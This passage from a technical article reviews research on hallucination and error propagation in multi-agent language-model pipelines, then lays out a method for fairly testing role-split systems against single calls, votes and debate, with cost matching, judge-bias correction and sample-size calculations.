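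Jang and colleagues suggest that a team helps only if its model can revise text well, since a debater, a moderator and a refiner all rewrite text that copies of the same model produced. With four models, the orderings would match by chance one time in 24, so the evidence is weak. The list of errors may also not account for all of the 53%. Only explanations with flagged errors went back to the model, and a second attempt at items chosen for their errors will usually contain fewer of them even without feedback. That makes Llama's failure to improve more striking.

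If the explanation is right, the clarifier's value depends on what its model does after a doubt arises. In the song run, the coordinator raised a doubt about the performer, and the executor responded with a more detailed claim that was also wrong.

The study doesn't test the three-role setup. Every agent attempts the whole task, no agent has to withhold an answer, and none can search for documents. The study also didn't include GPT-OSS-120B, the executor in OrchMAS. The individual labels are noisy. Two human annotators agreed on only 64% of the MedExpQA claims they both labeled, and the judge matched them about as well as they matched each other. Averages over hundreds of explanations are less noisy, but small differences between systems still deserve little weight.

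### A screening study with the opposite result

Ye, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning*, report a large fall in hallucination with several agents. Their system reads the transcript of an interview and predicts the person's score on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire with a scale from 0 to 24. The division of work is closer to a researcher and a clarifier than anything in the previous study:

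1. A perception agent lists symptoms that it finds in the transcript.
2. A knowledge agent retrieves psychiatric criteria for them.
3. A reasoning agent estimates the score and explains it.
4. An audit agent compares the explanation with the original transcript and can revise the score.

Direct prompting of a single model led to hallucinations in 29.7% of cases, chain-of-thought prompting in 21.4% and the four agents in 7.6%. A case counted if it contained an unsupported symptom, invented behaviour or an unjustified increase in severity. These rates per case aren't comparable with rates per claim. For example, if each claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, an explanation with ten claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one false one.

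The design can't show that splitting the work caused the fall, because the four agents also had retrieved criteria and an instruction to check their work against the transcript, and the single model had neither. One model given both might have done as well. Chain-of-thought prompting without any extra agent produced 8.3 points of the 22.1-point fall.

Ye and colleagues credit the audit agent with reducing hallucination the most, but when they removed agents one at a time, they reported only the error in the predicted score. Removing the perception agent increased the average error the most, from 5.02 to 5.31 points, while removing the audit agent increased it to 5.24.

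The hallucination rates are hard to interpret. The final test used 37 interviews, but neither 21.4% nor 7.6% is a possible share of 37 cases, or of the 111 that three repetitions would give. The rates may come from a larger set that includes the interviews used to develop the prompts. They may also mix models, because in the same comparison the prediction error listed for direct prompting is for LLaMA-3.1 and the other two are for Qwen2.5. The paper doesn't state who judged the hallucinations or whether the judges knew which system had produced each case.

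Three worked examples of the audit are less impressive than the headline figure. In one, the audit lowered the predicted score from 5 to 3 when the true score was 2. In another, it lowered the score from 6 to 4 when the true score was 5, so the prediction was off by one point both before and after. In the third, it left the score at 18. The perception agent had given slowed movement the maximum rating in that example, although the patient's printed words mention tiredness, poor sleep, loss of appetite and trouble concentrating but not slowing. The audit marked this symptom as slightly overrated and kept it as partly supported.

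The study is still evidence that a pipeline can produce better-supported explanations when it retrieves outside criteria and has a checker reread the transcript. The clinical teams Jang and colleagues tested had neither retrieval nor a dedicated checker of that kind. The two results are compatible if the benefit comes from the retrieval and the rereading.

### How a false claim gains authority

In the film run, the coordinator wrote that the researcher's reply "confirms" that the directors are from different countries, and that no further verification was needed. But this was the only reply, so it had no earlier finding to confirm. By the last turn, a guess about a director had been treated first as evidence and then as confirmed evidence, though nobody had checked it.

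Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for this kind of process in six medical systems whose agents play specialists. They read logs to build a list of ten recurring failures, then had a language model check for those failures at set points in 14,400 cases, without intervening.

In the clearest example, an agent asked about a pathology image chose the correct option but described a specimen label as a "surgical clamp" and the image as a view of an operation. The other agents built on that description instead of looking at the image again, and all of them ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Scoring only the first agent's choice would have missed the error that led to it.

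Unsupported observations like this one appeared in 16.63% of cases. In 98.42% of cases, at least one agent repeated its initial view during the discussion instead of going back to the source. Repetition is reasonable when an agent's first view was right, but it means that another round of discussion is rarely an independent check.

Agents can also defer to a role name instead of weighing the evidence. In one case, two specialists read a scan one way, but the agent that combined the opinions followed the one labelled "Radiology" and got the answer wrong. The auditor found such deference in 35.30% of first attempts to combine opinions, 63.23% of second attempts and 68.75% of third. Part of this rise may come from the mix of cases, since not every system or case reaches a third attempt, but the rate also rose within MedAgents, one of the six systems, from 42.4% to 72.1%. In 42.73% of cases,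 agents failed to use the specialist knowledge that their role implied. Calling an agent a verifier or clarifier may therefore make later agents trust its replies more without making the replies better.

Agreement on an answer can hide disagreement about the facts. Three specialists chose the same answer to a cancer question but used incompatible rules for judging how far the disease had spread. The agent that combined their views called the conflict a difference in terminology. A clarifier that compares only conclusions would make the same mistake.

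The auditor's percentages are approximate, since medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 failures it flagged in a test sample, and it missed 6 others. The six systems had no search tools, and many cases involved images, where a first written description can easily replace the picture itself. Zhu and colleagues trace many consequential errors to the handover between agents, when a claim loses the link to its source. A text pipeline has the same weakness if the evidence packet contains statements without the passages they came from.

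Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, express this spread as a formula. Let π_i be the chance that agent i makes an error of its own, and t_{j→i} the chance that it adopts an error from agent j. The total chance h_i that agent i passes on an error is

h_i = 1 − (1 − π_i) × ∏_j (1 − t_{j→i} × h_j)

The product runs over all agents whose output agent i reads. They use it to estimate which agents are likely to fail before any of them has replied, but it also shows what a clarifier has to achieve. Suppose a researcher is wrong 20% of the time. The clarifier adds errors of its own 5% of the time and accepts 80% of the researcher's. The assistant adds errors 2% of the time and accepts 95% of what it receives. Then

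h_clarifier = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.20) = 0.202

h_assistant = 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.202) ≈ 0.208

This clarifier stops one in five of the researcher's errors, but the final error rate is still slightly higher than the researcher's own. If it stopped half of them, the final error rate would be about 15.5%. The formula treats the sources of error as independent, which is optimistic when one model plays every role.

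### Finding where the error began

If a false claim spreads through a run, a developer needs to know which step introduced it. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find that step. It used 693 runs from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps each. People marked 443 of the runs as hallucinated and, in each, identified the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. Thirteen models then had to find the same step.

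Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 41.1%, against 8.7% for random guessing. It found 64.4% of the errors that began in reasoning but only 25.4% of those that began in planning, a category that includes introducing facts that don't exist. An invented film director would probably belong there. The task is hard for people too, since the annotators initially agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases. The benchmark is also harder than usual because its builders discarded runs on which four models gave the same verdict. Models from late 2026 would probably score higher.

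The step was harder to find in longer runs. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Reading a run one step at a time and stopping at the first error noticed raised GPT-5's overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 19.0% to 35.9%. GPT-5 used about 3.4 times as many tokens this way.

These results favour checking each hop as it arrives over reviewing the whole record at the end. *SAFE* (2026) applies the same idea during multi-hop question answering, with a verifier that checks each step before the model generates the next. In the film run, such a verifier would have had to check the name Derrick Ku against a source other than the executor's memory before the coordinator compared any countries.

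AgentHallu counts a run as hallucinated only if the final answer is wrong, so it would classify both the film run and the song run as free of hallucination. To catch these runs, a tester has to compare the names in the evidence with a reference even when the answer is correct.

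## Running a fair test

The OrchMAS results don't show which parts of the role split are worth using. A developer can find out by running seven systems with the same questions, model and documents.

### The systems to run

| System | How it works | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Plain call | One call lists the relevant facts and then answers | The other systems, as the starting point |
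| One call, all instructions | One call follows the researcher's, clarifier's and assistant's instructions in turn | The plain call, for the effect of the instructions |
| Vote | Several plain calls answer independently, and the most common answer wins | The full split, to see whether repeated answers make equally good use of the tokens |
| Debate | Several agents answer the whole question, read one another's answers and revise | The full split, for the effect of dividing the work |
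| Neutral names | The full split, with the agents called Agent 1, 2 and 3 | One call with all instructions, for the effect of separate calls and restricted inputs |
| Full split | Researcher, clarifier and assistant | Neutral names, for the effect of the role names |
| No clarifier | The researcher's evidence goes straight to the assistant | The full split, for the effect of the clarifier |

The first test should give every system the same saved passages for each question. If each system ran its own searches, one might answer better only because its query happened to find better passages. A second test can then let the systems search, with the same tool and the same search limit.

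Every system must also get the same wording of each question. When Tran and Kiela had a model rephrase the four-hop MuSiQue questions without changing their meaning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy as a single agent rose from 33.1% to 35.8%. That gain is as large as many of the differences between systems.

The tester should write the prompts using about 50 pilot questions, revise each system's prompts the same number of times, and then leave them unchanged for the main test. The vote should use whichever single-call prompt did better in the pilot.

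Removing the clarifier removes both its search for ambiguity and a whole call. If the clarifier seems to help, the tester can replace it with a call that receives the same input but is told only to rewrite the evidence clearly. If this works equally well, the benefit comes from the extra call, not the search for ambiguity.

### Matching the cost

Total tokens are the best single quantity to match, because they include the prompts and evidence that each agent rereads. The tester adds up the prompt, reasoning and answer tokens from every call in the pilot. Suppose the full split averages 7,200 tokens per question and a plain call averages 1,500. A vote among five plain calls uses about 7,500, which is close enough. For debate, the tester can match the total by changing the number of agents or rounds.

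The two single-call systems will usually still cost less, and there is no reason to pad them to match. If a single call does as well as the role-separated system, the developer can save the money.

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, a vote among five answers scored an F1 of 67.3 on HotpotQA, below the 71.2 for a single answer with chain-of-thought prompting. A program should group answers with the same meaning before counting votes, or "Newport" and "Newport, Wales" will split the vote.

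Systems that use the same number of tokens can still differ in latency, the time a user waits. Five voting calls can run at once, but the researcher, clarifier and assistant must run in order. The tester should therefore report calls and latency alongside tokens. Shaikh measured latency with one question running at a time, because parallel requests queued for the same processor and made each question look slower.

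Token totals can also overstate the time and money a method takes when a server reuses earlier computation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* ran one set of roles on coding problems with Qwen3-8B, both in separate calls and in a single conversation. The conversation raised the average input from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens, but the time per problem barely changed, at 53.5 seconds compared with 55.0. Providers often charge less for reused tokens, so the tester should count them separately.

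A requested thinking budget is a poor measure of how many tokens a model uses, because the model may stop well below it. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 thinking tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the single agent used an average of 1,687 by Google's count. The reasoning text Google returned was only about 359 tokens long. Tran and Kiela suspect the count includes reasoning that Google doesn't show.

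They matched the requested budgets because those were all they could control directly. A developer choosing a system to deploy should match the number of tokens the provider bills, or use an open-weight model and count the tokens directly.

### The scoring sheet

Each test question needs a reference answer and a list of the facts required to reach it, with a source for each fact. The tester can then fill in five scores:

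| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Share of answers with the same meaning as the reference |
| Supported evidence | Share of the claims in each response that a source supports, averaged over the questions |
| Right answers from false evidence | Share of correct answers that rest on a claim a source contradicts |
| Refusals | Share of questions the system declines to answer, counted separately for questions with and without enough evidence |
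| Spoiled answers | Share of answers that were right before the clarifier's changes and wrong after them |

To score the evidence, a person or a judge model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not settled by the sources, much as in the clinical study by Jang and colleagues. A system can raise its share of supported claims by making fewer or safer ones, so the tester should also count how many of the required facts the system finds. The evidence can come from a randomly chosen call that gave the winning answer in a vote, or from the final message that gave it in a debate.

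To test refusals, the tester removes a necessary passage from about 100 extra questions and checks that no other passage contains the same fact. With that many questions, the refusal rate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. The refusal rate on answerable questions also matters, because a system that always refuses would score perfectly on the questions with missing evidence.

To count the answers the clarifier spoils or repairs, the tester should save the researcher's output and run the assistant on it twice, once with the clarifier's changes and once without. Reusing this output keeps a new mistake by the researcher from being blamed on the clarifier.

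Two checks on the test itself are worth doing first. One is a null test, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare two samples from the same model. For this setup, the tester runs the full split twice and compares the scores. A large difference means the scores are too noisy or the scoring is inconsistent. The other check is to put a wrong name into 50 evidence packets and count how many the clarifier and the judge catch.

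### Checking an automatic judge

A language model can do much of the scoring, but it makes mistakes, so its raw scores are usually biased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for this by having people label some of the same answers. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is θ, the judge will accept a share p of the answers:

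p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected accuracy:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The same formulas work for evidence, with supported and unsupported claims in place of right and wrong answers.

A judge's errors can make two equally accurate systems appear different. Suppose the full split and the single call are both right 55% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers from each. It also accepts 10% of the single call's wrong answers and 20% of the split's, perhaps because the split's answers look more carefully checked. The judge would then score the single call at 56.75% and the split at 61.25%, a 4.5-point difference caused entirely by its errors.

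People need to label answers from each system separately, because a judge's accuracy can differ between systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judges with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in favour of the worse one. Fiedler advises more caution about all estimates, including corrected ones, when J is low.

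Even separate labels may leave too much uncertainty. With 200 labelled answers per system, a true accuracy of 55%, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, the labels alone make the corrected difference uncertain by about 7 points either way. When answers are short, a person only has to grade the questions on which the two systems' answers differ, because identical answers to a question must get the same score.

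Evidence claims have no such shortcut, so two people should label a shared sample without knowing which system wrote each claim. Their agreement with each other then gives a standard for assessing the judge.

### How many questions to use

The number of questions depends on the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose the single call is right 55% of the time and the split 60%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, called 80% power, and a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. If each system answers its own random sample, the number of questions per system is

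n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.24) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Solving the formula for the difference gives the smallest gap a test can reliably detect. With 96 questions per system, the number that the OrchMAS scores imply, that gap is about 20 points.

Running both systems on the same questions usually reduces the number needed. Some questions are hard for every system, and with separate samples one system may get more of them by luck. Shared questions remove that source of luck. If d is the share of questions that only one of the two systems gets right and δ is the difference in accuracy, then

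n = 7.84 × (d − δ²) / δ²

If the two systems' errors were unrelated, d would be 49% in this example and n would again be about 1,530. But real systems tend to fail on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that pairing typically halves the variance, which reduces n to about 780. In Tran and Kiela's comparison of a single agent with the sequential system on Gemini 2.5 Flash, d was only 16.7%. With that value of d, about 515 questions would be enough. The pilot gives a rough value of d for the developer's own questions.

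A developer with few questions can have each system answer them several times and average the scores for each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a test with 198 questions can detect a gap of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't make the questions more representative. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce this randomness, because that changes the model's behaviour and can make the scores vary more from question to question.

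Questions that share an article or a hop are not fully independent. On a reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. The tester should choose questions with little overlap or analyze each related group as one unit.

Testing many pairs of systems also makes a false finding more likely. The tester should choose one main comparison in advance, such as the full split against one call with all instructions. Holm's method can then correct for the six other comparisons in the table of systems. It requires a p-value below 0.05/6 for the strongest result, below 0.05/5 for the next, and so on. Detecting a five-point gain at the strictest threshold takes about 1,200 shared questions instead of 780.

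*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for these calculations. Applied to a published ranking of nine models on more than 14,000 questions, it showed that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models could be due to chance.

### What to do with the results

A difference that could be due to chance doesn't prove that two systems are equally good. Before the test, the developer should decide on the smallest gain that would justify the cost, for example five points. If both systems answer the same 780 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the measured difference. A measured lead of one point would make a five-point gain unlikely. A lead of three points would be inconclusive, because the true gain could be anywhere from zero to more than six points.

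In the table below, "no better" means that the interval excludes a gain worth paying for.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The full split is no better than one call with all instructions on answers or evidence | Use the single call |
| The split beats the single call, but a vote of equal cost does as well on both answers and evidence | Use the vote if its gain justifies the cost |
| Neutral names do as well as the role names | Keep the separate calls only if they beat the single call, and ignore the names |
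| The split does no better with the clarifier than without it | Remove the clarifier |
| The split gives better evidence but no more correct answers | Use it where people read or act on the evidence |
| The split gives more correct answers but no better evidence | Use it only where the answer alone matters, and don't present it as a way to reduce hallucination |
| The split gives fewer wrong answers but refuses more often | Use it if the wrong answers avoided would cost more than the right answers lost |
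| The split improves both answers and evidence, and beats the vote at equal cost | Use the split |
| The interval includes both no gain and a worthwhile gain | Test more questions, or keep the simpler system for now |

When accuracy rises but the evidence doesn't improve, the developer should look at the correct answers that rest on false evidence. If most are answers to comparison questions, the system may be getting them right by luck, as OrchMAS did when it named the wrong director for *Beauty and Bullets*. Its accuracy could then fall on users' questions if fewer of them have yes-or-no answers. If the false claims come mainly from the researcher's memory, giving the researcher documents is a better next step than adding another agent.
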